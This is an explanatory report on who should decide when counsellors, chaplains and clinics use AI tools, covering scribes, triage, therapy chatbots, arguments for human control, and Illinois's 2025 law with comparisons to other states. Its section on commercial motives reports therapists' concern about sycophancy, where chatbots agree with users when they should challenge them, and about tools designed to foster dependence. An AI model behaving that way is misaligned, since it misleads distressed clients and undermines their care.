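# Human oversight of AI tools in therapy and pastoral care: who decides, and which decisions must stay with humans

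## What are these AI tools, and what does overseeing one involve?

Counsellors, psychotherapists, chaplains and clergy now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as typing up notes and answering clients at night. Most of the newer tools run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a request. The idea of a machine that converses like a therapist is much older. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that held typed conversations, in the 1960s. Routine professional use is recent. In an American Psychological Association survey reported by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2025), 56% of psychologists used AI tools in their practice, up from 29% a year earlier.

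Human oversight means the arrangements that keep people in control of how such a tool affects someone's care, including who checks its output, who steps in and who can stop it. How much these arrangements can achieve depends heavily on who receives the output first. A trained counsellor can read a draft before it affects the client, whereas a chatbot's reply reaches the client as soon as the program produces it. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) divides the field in roughly this way, into "copilots" that assist a professional and "substitutive" AI that replaces one. The division is useful but coarse, since some tools talk directly to the client under a therapist's supervision.

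### The tools

Note-taking tools, or AI scribes, transcribe a session and draft the clinical note, which the professional corrects and signs. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 26% of more than 2,000 psychiatrists used AI for clinical notes. Professionals use these tools to save time. Roca and colleagues cite reports of 40 to 60% less time spent on notes, though some come from the industry. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025) reports a saving of just under four hours a week among practitioners who use AI for administrative work. In the same survey, 13.3% of active users had entered protected health information, the American legal term for identifiable patient data, into an AI tool.

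Decision-support tools suggest a diagnosis, a prognosis or a treatment plan to the clinician. Psypilot, the platform that Roca and colleagues present as their example, takes in questionnaire results and case notes, retrieves related passages from clinical guidelines and other curated material, and produces drafts for the clinician to verify. The researchers concede that the assembled platform still needs independent evaluation in routine practice. Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) describe coTherapist, a research system from India that answers narrower questions. A therapist can ask it about a technique or a gentler way to phrase a question, and can open the textbook passages behind the answer. Its main tests used simulated queries, so they provide little evidence about its effect on clients.

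Much decision support is less formal than either system. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found that 30.5% of respondents used generative AI at work daily or weekly, most commonly to look things up and check facts. Some British therapists also ask a chatbot about ethical dilemmas between meetings with their supervisor, according to *AI in Counselling and Psychotherapy* (Moss, 2025), an article for a British counselling society.

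Screening tools look for signs that a person may have a problem, and triage tools sort people by urgency. With both, the client usually answers questions and the service receives the result. Moss describes chatbots that give new clients initial support and triage advice. Other systems use health records, voice recordings or smartphone data. Roca and colleagues report that some models distinguish people with depression or anxiety from healthy controls with reasonable accuracy. A clinic's task is harder, because almost everyone who fills in a screening form there is distressed and the clinic has to identify who needs help urgently.

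A between-session tool is a chatbot that a client uses between therapy appointments and that the therapist has some access to. One example is the coaching tool of Grow Therapy, an American network of therapists. The therapist's access distinguishes such tools from the chatbots that many clients use on their own. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports a survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists, about a third of whom had patients using AI as a second therapist. For a client, opening ChatGPT after a hard session is similar to using a between-session tool, but her counsellor sees none of the conversation. In the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026), Olivia Uwamahoro, who co-chairs the association's AI working group, accepts chatbots as a support for work that clients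 do in therapy, but advises against using them in a crisis or for diagnosis.

Stand-alone therapy chatbots, which Illinois and Nevada restricted by law in 2025, offer treatment with no therapist in the conversation. The best-known research example is Therabot, from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. The trial enrolled adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders, and Therabot users improved more than people on a waiting list, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026). A waiting list is a weak comparison, so the result suggests that Therabot was better than waiting but doesn't show how it would compare with a counsellor.

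Far more people turn to general chatbots, which their makers did not build as therapy. In a poll of 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 16% had asked an AI tool for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 28% of those under 30. Only 9% of all adults had talked through personal concerns with one, which is the use closest to counselling. Larger figures in the press often describe a narrower group. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), for example, counts only people who already use generative AI. Among those in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health, 42% said they later saw a mental health professional. Many of the others presumably had no counsellor who could oversee their use. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports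 a British Psychological Society poll in which 88% of practitioners raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight, though the poll reached only 197 people.

Faith chatbots answer religious and moral questions, or offer prayer and comfort. Magisterium AI draws its answers from Catholic teaching documents, while Text With Jesus replies in the voice of a biblical figure. A user may ask either one about a point of doctrine or about a troubled marriage, the kind of problem people used to bring to a priest.

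### The people

The client receives the care, consents to it or refuses it, and has no duty of confidentiality. The other parties differ widely in who can discipline them and what they must keep confidential. In the table, a licensed professional is someone the state authorises to provide therapy and can discipline. Chaplains give spiritual care, meaning professional care for religious, spiritual and existential needs, usually in hospitals and other institutions. Clergy also offer religious counselling, which is faith-based and does not claim to be clinical therapy. The entries describe what is usual in the United States and Britain, but local rules vary.

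| Party | State licence | Secrecy | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed professional | Yes | Law and professional code, with exceptions | Before full licensure; throughout a career in some professions |
| Clinical supervisor | Usually, in the same or a related profession | Covers what the supervisee reports | Varies |
| Chaplain | Usually none; professional bodies certify or register | Institution's rules, and religious rules where they apply | Employer and often a faith body |
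| Clergy | None for pastoral work | Religious rules, strictest for Catholic confession | Religious superiors, seldom case by case |
| Employer (clinic, hospital, platform) | Often one for the facility | Health privacy law | Inspectors and regulators |
| Developer | None as a therapist | Contracts, privacy policy and data law | Depends on how the law classes the tool |

Regulators do not take part in the care itself, but a licensing board can take away a psychologist's right to practise, and a medical-device agency can keep some products off the market. Not everyone who does therapeutic work answers to a board. British law does not protect the titles "counsellor" and "psychotherapist", so many practitioners there join voluntary registers instead of holding a state licence. Developers are even further outside this system. A user may tell a company's chatbot about a suicide plan or admit to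 abuse, and nobody at the company needs to hold a therapist's licence that a board could withdraw.

### Forms of oversight

The strictest form of oversight is human-in-the-loop, in which a person must review and approve each AI output before it takes effect. Psypilot follows this model by producing its outputs as drafts, and it logs relevant events so that someone can later trace what happened. Roca and colleagues recommend that such tools require the clinician to actively confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. Prior approval works for a treatment plan, which can wait for review. It suits live chat badly, because approving every line would delay the replies and the client would in effect be writing to the counsellor.

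Tools that talk to clients therefore tend to run human-on-the-loop, meaning the AI acts by itself while people monitor it, handle flagged cases and can stop it. Escalation means passing a case from the tool to a human who can act on it. Staff who read only flagged conversations will miss any dangerous conversation that the software fails to flag.

A partial remedy is to have someone read a random sample of all conversations afterwards, flagged or not. If a clinic reads 5% of them, any single bad conversation has a 95% chance of being missed. The chance of catching at least one of *n* bad conversations is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half only when *n* reaches 14. Audits are therefore good at finding recurring faults but do little for a client whose conversation has just gone wrong.

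Oversight also depends on someone being able to switch the tool off. A counsellor can stop using it with one client, an employer can withdraw it from a whole service, and a developer can shut it down for everyone. Losing the tool is hard on clients who have come to rely on it, so somebody also has to plan what they will get in its place.

None of these labels guarantees that the human is paying attention. A counsellor who clicks "approve" on thirty draft notes at the end of a long day is formally in the loop, even if they barely read the notes.

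### Deciding, approving and answering for it

People often say that a human "makes the final decision" when they mean one of three things. Deciding means choosing among the options. Approving means accepting or rejecting an option that a person or program has already chosen. Being answerable means having to justify the result and possibly facing a penalty for it. A trainee counsellor may decide on a plan that her supervisor approves, and the supervisor or the clinic may have to answer for it.

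AI tools separate the three in a new way. An approver sees what is on the screen and may not think of a treatment the program didn't list. Yet she remains answerable. Roca and colleagues find broad agreement across legal and policy analyses that clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions, even where AI plays a substantial part.

They also separate prediction from decision, with the copilot estimating what might happen under different options and the psychologist choosing. The two can overlap, though. A risk score is only a prediction, but whoever sets a service's rule to phone only clients who score above a certain number has made a decision about every future client.

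### One client's week

Dana, an invented client whose mother died in the spring, fills in a clinic's intake form on her phone. The form includes the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire with nine questions scored from 0 to 3. The ninth asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Dana scores 14 out of 27, which is in the moderate range, and answers "several days" to the ninth question, which is worth one point. If the clinic's rule flags only totals of 20 or more, she joins the ordinary queue. If it flags any answer above zero on the ninth question, someone phones her that day. The software applies the rule, but whoever wrote it months earlier, without knowing Dana, decided which answers would prompt a call.

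On Wednesday she meets her counsellor and decides to let an AI scribe transcribe the session. The draft note mentions low mood, poor sleep and the bereavement, but leaves out a remark about drinking alone most evenings. The omission is also a small decision, although no person made it, because it affects what the next reader of the record will know. The counsellor either restores the remark or misses it, and is responsible for the note once she signs it.

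By Thursday a decision-support tool has used the questionnaire and the note to suggest a diagnosis of depression and twelve sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and action. Moss imagines a similar case, in which a tool classifies a client as depressed from face and voice while the therapist knows that the client is grieving. Dana's counsellor also thinks that grief explains most of what she has seen, so she sets the diagnosis aside and plans six sessions about the loss, with a review at the end. She has decided on a plan herself rather than approving the tool's draft, but Dana still has to say whether she wants the six sessions.

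At 1:40 on Sunday morning, Dana opens her clinic's between-session tool and types that she can't see the point of any of it. The program classifies her message and either offers a breathing exercise or shows a crisis number and alerts the person on call. No human approves the reply before she reads it. The developer has already decided how sensitive the alert should be, and the clinic has decided whether anyone is on call at the weekend. On Monday, her counsellor chooses whether to read the conversation. If Dana had used a general chatbot instead, her counsellor would know about that night only if Dana told her.

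## Why should the counsellor, and not the tool, decide?

Dana's counsellor set aside the tool's diagnosis because she thought Dana was grieving rather than depressed. She may have been right, but counsellors are sometimes wrong, and a well-tested tool might assess some cases more accurately. The argument for letting the counsellor decide must therefore hold even when she judges badly.

Defenders of human control usually give five reasons: accountability, knowledge, the healing relationship, trust, and the commercial motives behind many tools. People tend not to distinguish between these reasons, although they justify quite different arrangements. A reason may justify requiring a human to decide on the plan. It may justify only requiring a human to be present, so that the client has a person to talk to, wherever the plan came from. Or it may justify only requiring a human to audit the tool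 by reading samples of its work afterwards, with the power to stop it.

### Someone with a licence to lose

Gavazzi (2025), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Replace Human Psychologists*, argues that people should make clinical decisions because whoever makes them must be open to investigation and penalty when care falls below standard. Nobody can suspend or fine a chatbot, but a licensing board can investigate a psychologist, hold a hearing and punish her, and she can understand what she did and practise differently.

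M.A.E. Merbis, a reader who commented under Gavazzi's article in 2026, calls part of this argument circular. Licensing rules assume a human practitioner because the people who wrote them had human practitioners in mind, so the rules are no evidence that only a human could do the work. A legislature could make a company answer to a health regulator for what its chatbot does. Remedial training also has a rough equivalent, since a developer can correct a model and the correction reaches every client at once. The objection leaves intact the more modest claim that some identifiable person must be accountable for harm and for putting it right.

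The person held accountable need not choose each client's plan. A clinic director, for example, answers for many decisions she never saw. But it would be unfair to punish a counsellor for a recommendation she had no real chance to overrule, so where the law holds her accountable, the argument supports leaving the decision with her. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (2026), which describes a system for automated clinical supervision, adds that accountability holds only if supervisors genuinely evaluate the recommendations, so organisations should track from the first day how often supervisors override them.

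Gavazzi also worries about scale. A therapist's malpractice usually harms a limited number of people, but a suicide-risk model trained on unrepresentative data could misjudge thousands, and the pattern might stay invisible without large audits. A counsellor with twenty clients can't see that pattern however carefully she reviews each case. This concern is therefore an argument for having a person audit the tool across all cases, rather than for having the counsellor decide each one.

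This argument holds however good the models are, because even a chatbot that outperformed every psychologist in Pennsylvania would have no licence to lose. But it depends on the law, which can change.

### What the counsellor knows

Dana's counsellor heard her remark about drinking, which was missing from the draft note, and saw how she looked when she made it. According to the argument from knowledge, which generalises from cases like this, the counsellor will decide better than the tool because sound decisions need the client's history and what she shows without saying it, and only the counsellor has both.

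In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, several experts answer the same questions. One of them, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron, describes a clinician's feel for the "texture" of a patient's life, which comes through tone of voice and shifts in body language. Gavazzi gives the hardest example, the decision whether to hospitalise a suicidal patient against their will. The clinician weighs how immediate the intent is, what means the patient has at hand, who is at home, and whether the despair is chronic or the patient tends to act on impulse.

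The last step is the weak one, because having more information doesn't guarantee using it well. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* recounts a study by Hannan and colleagues in which therapists predicted how 550 patients would fare. They expected three to get worse, but forty did, so they missed at least 37. Experience may not help much. Merbis cites a large study by Goldberg and colleagues (2016) in which therapists' results slipped slightly as they gained experience, though Barron tells his patients that he is a better clinician than he was five years ago, and he may be right.

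Outcomes also differ between therapists. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* reports a Dutch trial with 254 patients and 59 therapists, in which the choice of therapist explained 3 to 8% of the variation in outcomes. The share looked larger in the psychodynamic arm, where therapists worked from principles, than in the arm where they followed a cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) manual, though the difference was statistically clear on only one measure. If the difference is real, a client's outcome depends more on which therapist she sees when therapists have more room for their own judgement.

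AI tools are improving. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) had 227 people take part in live sessions with a plain language model, a model with the company Limbic's added layer of clinical reasoning, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two expert clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which, and scored the enhanced models above the therapists. However, this is Limbic's account of its own product. The raters also worked from transcripts, which don't record tone or posture, and they judged skill at conducting CBT, which is different from the knowledge of a client that a counsellor gains over two years.

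Technical progress could therefore weaken this argument more than the others. It supports leaving a decision to the counsellor only where the counsellor's extra knowledge improves the result, and that may not be true of spotting deterioration. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* links lower rates of deterioration to progress monitoring, in which software compares a patient's scores with the expected course and notifies the clinician when they depart from it. The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, asks whether future clients would want a therapist without an AI in the loop.

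However, a tool can learn what the counsellor knows only if somebody lets it listen to the sessions, and *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* points out that clients who know software is processing their sessions may speak differently. Dana might then not mention the drinking, so the tool still wouldn't know about it.

### Being understood by a person

Many therapists would say that the discussion so far misses the point, because therapy is more than a series of correct decisions. A client heals partly because another person understands her. A program does not understand anyone in that sense, so therapy without a person lacks part of what heals her.

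Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, surveyed 766 mental health professionals and analysed comments from 354 of them, in 25 countries. This conviction was the most prominent theme, and some expressed it forcefully. Psychodynamic therapists, who work with unconscious feelings and early relationships, were especially emphatic. *Beyond the black box* makes their case using the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's idea that the therapist provides a "holding environment", a steady presence that can take in powerful emotions without being overwhelmed. Some clients agree. In *A bridge, not a destination*, an analysis of YouTube comments, one person recalls that their healing started when a therapist was openly horrified by their childhood. This client valued the therapist's horror itself, not just words expressing it, which a chatbot could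 also produce.

Blease and colleagues call the claim a professional assumption rather than an established fact. It can be read as a causal claim that clients recover better with a human, or as a value claim that being understood by a person matters to people even if their symptoms would improve without it.

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested the causal version unusually directly. Four groups of adults with social anxiety took a nine-week online course and received written feedback about once a week, two groups from a language model and two from human therapists. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source and lied to the other. On a scale from 0 to 68, people with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse off than people with human feedback, with a 95% confidence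 interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. People's beliefs about the source made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to the alliance, meaning their bond and sense of shared purpose with whoever was helping them.

The trial is only weak evidence against the causal version. It stopped early with 263 of a planned 480 participants, too few to establish that AI feedback was no worse by the researchers' own margin. A fifth group, which took the course without feedback, improved about as much as the others. If a human's weekly notes did no detectable good, it is not surprising that AI notes did about as well.

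Other trials are just as hard to interpret. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety fell about two points further with the AI than in either of the other groups. The gap was almost identical in both comparisons, so group therapy apparently did no more for anxiety than waiting, which makes it a weak comparison. Group therapy also isn't the one-to-one relationship that therapists have in mind. The trial is evidence against the philosopher Tekin's doubt, quoted in *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, that a person and a bot can form an alliance. Students reported something like one, and those who felt it more strongly tended to improve more. By contrast, Kuta (2026) found no significant difference between groups on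 depression or anxiety in a smaller chatbot trial.

The value version is harder to refute with trials of this kind. *The algorithmic patient* warns of a "Turing trap", the temptation to judge an AI therapist only by whether it reproduces the outputs of human therapy. People's choices suggest that they care about more than outputs. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose repeatedly between a reply from a human and one from ChatGPT, both correctly labelled. In three experiments, participants chose the human 57 to 62% of the time but rated the AI replies they received higher. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller when the human replies came from crisis responders and others whom raters had picked for their empathy.

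Even if the relationship argument succeeds, it supports having a human present but gives little reason for that human to decide. A counsellor could sit with Dana while she talks about her mother and still let a tool set the number of sessions. A human can also decide without being present. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, a psychologist who never met the clients checked every AI message before it was sent and altered none of them.

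The two demands can conflict. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that presence needs undivided attention, and that managing prompts during a session drains it. A counsellor who supervises a tool while her client is speaking may oversee the tool better but give the client less attention. Some therapists whom Blease and colleagues surveyed had the opposite experience with AI scribes, which freed them from taking notes and let them attend to the client.

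### Confiding in someone who owes you something

Therapy depends on what clients are willing to say. According to the argument from trust, they speak openly because the counsellor is a professional with a duty to protect their interests and keep their secrets. A tool has no such duty, so clients will hold back if it replaces the counsellor. Gavazzi comes close to this argument when he writes about fidelity, the principle that obliges clinicians to keep their commitments and put the patient's interests first.

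The prediction that people need a human listener often fails. Some people talk more freely to a machine because it cannot judge them, according to *The algorithmic patient*. In *Students' Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy*, students stressed the value of human interaction in 16 of 20 interviews, but a few liked the thought of having nobody there to judge them. Participants in the Therabot trial reported trusting the chatbot about as much as people trust a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which 25 minutes of emotional disclosure helped people whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI.

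These findings refute the claim that clients won't confide in a machine, but they make the worry behind it more serious. A person who feels safe with a chatbot may tell it things she has never told anyone, even though nothing comparable to a counsellor's duty protects her.

The remedy is a listener with binding duties, which today means a human who is present. A law could instead place similar duties on developers, so this argument, like the one from accountability, depends on legal arrangements rather than on what the models can do.

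A professional's approval may not be enough to earn trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people judged advice labelled "human + AI" less empathic and less reliable than advice labelled "human", and no better than advice labelled "AI". The differences were small and the advice was medical, but a clinic that expects a counsellor's signature to reassure clients should probably check that it does. The clinic should also tell clients about the tool at the start, since *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026) warns that trust can erode when clients discover later that their therapist relied on AI summaries.

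### Who gains from a longer conversation

A good therapist works toward the point where the client no longer needs therapy. A company that earns more the longer people use its chatbot has a reason to keep them dependent on it. If nobody with a stake in a client's continued dependence should decide what help she gets or when it ends, such a company's tool shouldn't decide either.

There is little direct evidence about design motives, but one trial shows that people can spend more time with a tool without benefiting more. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, compared Limbic's app with digital workbooks. People spent 3.8 times as long with the app, but after six weeks it had proved only as effective as the workbooks. Limbic, which reports the result, presents the extra engagement as a selling point.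 The extra time may simply mean that people liked the app, and it might lead to greater benefit over a longer period.

Therapists see two related risks. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, several objected to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should question or correct them. Such agreement is pleasant but a poor basis for therapy. A therapist in *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* imagined a patient who chats with an AI for hours every day and whose bond with the therapist weakens as the bond with the AI grows.

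An obvious objection is that therapists have motives too. Many are paid by the session, and a counsellor who insists that only counsellors should decide is defending her own job. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* lists reasons why treatment continues when it isn't working, including that therapists don't want to disappoint their patients or admit that they haven't brought about enough change. Blease and colleagues say they cannot tell whether clinicians' warnings about AI reflect concern for patients or professional self-interest.

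Since both sides have a stake in the decision, the argument supports having a human auditor whom the company does not pay, but it doesn't show that the counsellor should decide. Technical progress will not weaken the case, because a more capable model could also be better at keeping people talking. A change of business model might weaken it, since a public health service that ran its own chatbot would have good reason to keep conversations short, perhaps too short.

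### Clients without a counsellor, and clients who don't want one

All five arguments are about a client who has a counsellor. Merbis's main objection to Gavazzi is that for a large proportion of people who need care, the alternative to AI is no care, because of cost, distance, waiting lists or shame. A rule that a counsellor must decide protects Dana, but it takes the tool away from someone on a waiting list and puts nothing in its place. Blease and colleagues make the same criticism of the clinicians they surveyed, most of whom never asked what AI should be compared to.

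The access objection is strong against any rule that requires a counsellor in every exchange, but it has two limits. First, people who can't see a counsellor often have options other than AI. A workbook or an online course is also cheap and always available, and in the trials by McFadyen and colleagues and Hlynsson and colleagues, plain self-help did about as well as the AI version. Second, the best-known evidence for AI therapy comes from a supervised tool, Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind it, writes for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that staff monitored the trial and that no generative AI is ready to treat people fully on its own. He accepts that oversight costs money and limits how many people a tool can reach, but he thinks the risks of going without it, such as missed crises, are currently too high. The access objection has little force against auditing,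 because a few staff can audit a service with thousands of users.

Other clients could see a counsellor but would rather not. Hlynsson and colleagues asked participants before treatment whose feedback they would choose. About 49% preferred a human, 37% had no preference and 13% preferred AI. The participants had social anxiety and had volunteered for an online course, so we can infer little about clients in general, but any single rule will go against some people's preferences.

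The client's claim to decide rests on consent. Her mind and her life are at stake, and a competent adult may refuse a treatment that her counsellor thinks best. On this view, asking whether the counsellor or the tool should decide leaves out the person with the strongest claim. She should decide whether an AI takes part in her care, whether a human reads what she types to it, and whether to accept the plan. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* recommends controls that let clients restrict or delete sensitive data, and *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* recommends a genuine way to opt out. If Wenger and colleagues are right, a service that assigned each client to whichever listener, human or AI, earned the better ratings would give many people one they would not have chosen.

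Her claim has limits. She can't choose a chatbot freely unless she knows what it does with a message about suicide, and few users know this. She can also choose to confide in it without choosing the threshold at which it alerts someone. The people who set that threshold still have to justify it to her and to everyone else who uses the tool.

### One task at a time, or human throughout

Barron offers a way to sort these claims by clinical task. Writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but giving his own view rather than the Academy's, he says that whether AI in mental health care needs human oversight "depends entirely on the task at hand". He proposes defining the task, describing how the AI would do it, and comparing that with how humans do it. Booking follow-up appointments or giving out standard advice on sleep needs little supervision, while making a definitive diagnosis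 needs a great deal.

The legal scholar Henry Greely reaches a similar conclusion by placing the burden of proof on a tool's promoters, who he says must show that it works at least as well without a human as with one. If they can, he would require no human in its direct use, though he insists that people must decide whether and how to use AI at all. Levenson adds that terrible cases involving chatbots will come to light, and that policymakers should judge them fairly by comparing their rate with the rate among human therapists.

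The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman disagrees with them. He thinks a human must always be in the loop, and that AI should add to human therapy but never replace it. One reason is that he knew of no evaluation of real outcomes that had shown AI to be safe and effective in mental health care. Newer trials weaken that point but don't settle it. He also argues that an AI cannot assess its own workings without bias, which is a good reason for outside auditors but doesn't by itself require a human in every conversation.

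Many of the therapists surveyed by Blease and colleagues take the stricter view that AI may help with paperwork and teaching materials, but humans should do all direct therapeutic work. Yet around four in ten of the professionals in the same sample used generative AI for treatment planning, which is an important part of therapy.

The main disagreement is over whether therapy can be divided into separate tasks. Barron's method assumes that it can, and he is clearly right about booking, drafting notes and scoring questionnaires. But if the relationship is itself the treatment, "support between sessions" is part of that relationship and can't be handed over as a separate job. Tasks also change while they are under way. A client who asks for advice on sleep may say two messages later that they don't want to wake up.

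One response is to set the level of oversight by the client's state instead of by the task. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) proposes that the AI reply on its own when the client's stress is low, that a moderator review its replies when stress is moderate, and that a professional step in directly when stress is high. This works better when a client becomes more distressed during a conversation, but someone still has to assess how distressed the client is, and at night the software will usually do it.

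Dana sent her message at 1:40 on Sunday morning. Kleinman's view would require her clinic to have a person on duty at that hour or to close the chat overnight. Barron's view would require the clinic to show that the tool handles such a message at least as well as the person who would otherwise have answered it, though there may have been nobody to answer it then.

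## Which decisions do laws and professional bodies reserve for humans?

Utah, Nevada and Illinois each passed a law on AI in mental health care in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont and Tennessee have since done the same. Most of these laws create reserved decisions, which are decisions that only a human may make under a law, a professional code or a religious rule. The laws reserve less than the public debate suggests. They commonly let an AI tool produce a result that a licensed professional must accept, so the professional may be approving a decision she did not make.

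### Illinois, clause by clause

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) took effect in August 2025. It limits which therapy tasks AI may assist with and makes the therapist responsible for following those limits.

The permitted tasks are divided into administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support covers appointments, billing and logistical messages that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support is closer to the therapy and includes keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, subject to a professional's review. It is unclear how a counsellor would follow one client through anonymised data. For both kinds of support, the professional keeps full responsibility for the tool's output and its use of data. Dana's counsellor could therefore use her AI scribe in Illinois,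 provided Dana had agreed in writing.

Section 20 of the Act lists four things that a licensed professional may not allow AI to do:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Under a review and approval requirement, a licensed professional must check and accept an AI recommendation before anyone uses it. In Illinois, this requirement applies only to recommendations and plans. A counsellor there may ask an AI tool for a twelve-session plan and adopt it after reading it, but she may not give her client a therapy chatbot to talk to, even if she reads the whole conversation afterwards.

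The Act bans independent decisions by AI tools but does not define "independent". A tool that discharges a client from a programme without anyone reviewing the decision has clearly decided independently. A tool that ranks treatments for a counsellor who always picks the top one is harder to classify.

The Act defines therapeutic communication as any exchange in a clinical or professional setting intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. Its examples include offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress. The breathing exercise that Dana's between-session tool might offer her at 1:40 on Sunday morning would almost certainly count, so in Illinois her counsellor could not let the tool offer it. The definition probably wouldn't apply if Dana opened ChatGPT in her own bedroom, with no clinic involved. She would therefore lose the tool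 her counsellor can monitor but could still turn to ChatGPT, where her counsellor can't read the conversations.

A separate Illinois rule bars anyone, including companies, from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. This covers a stand-alone chatbot sold as a therapist, but probably not the more widely used general chatbots whose makers never offer therapy.

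The ban on detecting emotions or mental states is the shortest of the four and may have the widest effect. The law doesn't define such detection and makes no exception for output that a professional has checked. On a literal reading, an Illinois therapist can't use a program that scans messages for signs of suicidal intent, even as a warning that a client is in danger, because the program detects a mental state. Legislators may instead have had in mind software that judges clients' feelings from their faces.

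The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers and music therapists but omits physicians, including psychiatrists, so the four prohibitions do not bind them. Read literally, the Act would also stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, since only a licensed professional may conduct it, but the legislature is very unlikely to have intended that.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. That is a serious sum for a counsellor in private practice, but the threat to a large company depends on what counts as one violation, which the Act leaves unclear. If each client conversation counted separately, a thousand of them could lead to penalties of up to $10 million.

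### Clergy, peers and self-help

The Act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support or self-help materials. Its stated purpose includes respecting people's choice and their access to community and faith-based support. States are also wary of supervising what clergy tell their congregations because of American constitutional law.

Religious counselling qualifies for the exemption if clergy, pastoral counsellors or other religious leaders provide it as part of their religious duties, if it is explicitly faith-based, and if nobody presents it as clinical care. A priest in Illinois may therefore ask a chatbot to plan his meetings with a couple whose marriage is failing, or use software to infer a parishioner's mood from emails. A psychologist who used such software on a client's emails would break the law. A pastoral counsellor who advertises psychotherapy loses the exemption, even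 if her methods are religious.

Hospital chaplains don't fit the definition well, because much of their spiritual care goes to patients with no religion. A chaplain who sits with a frightened atheist before surgery isn't offering anything explicitly faith-based. The Act defines therapy to include services that "improve" someone's mental health. It is debatable whether that covers the chaplain's visit, so a hospital that wants to give its chaplains an AI tool should take legal advice before relying on the exemption.

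The Act exempts counselling by religious leaders, but a faith chatbot, such as an app that answers in the voice of Jesus, does not qualify on its own. It also cannot qualify as peer support, which the Act limits to individuals with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. Its developer would have to argue that the app is a self-help resource that is open to the public and does not purport to offer therapy.

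### How other states differ

A National Law Review comparison of state laws that followed California's veto shows that states differ widely. Nevada, the strictest, bars companies from making AI mental health chatbots available and generally bars therapists from using AI for anything beyond administrative tasks. Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are AI.

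The table groups eight states by how they treat five decisions. The entries for Illinois come from the Act itself, and those for the other states come from lawyers' summaries in the National Law Review. "In effect" marks a result that follows from a broader rule. If a state is missing from a row, those summaries include no rule on that decision.

| Decision | Closed to AI | Open if a professional reviews and approves | Open on other terms |
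|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the client as therapy | Illinois; Nevada; in effect Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont, where therapy must come from a qualified professional | None | Colorado, if the therapist takes part live; Utah, if the chatbot discloses that it is AI; Tennessee, if nobody presents it as a therapist |
| Diagnosis | Nevada, in effect | Illinois, Colorado and Maine, in effect, because AI may not decide independently | None |
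| Treatment plan | Nevada, in effect; Rhode Island, with limited exceptions | Illinois; Colorado; Maine | None |
| Triage | Nevada, in effect | None by name | Colorado lets AI collect intake questionnaires |
| Reading emotions | Illinois; Nevada, in effect | None by name | Colorado and Maine have no outright ban |

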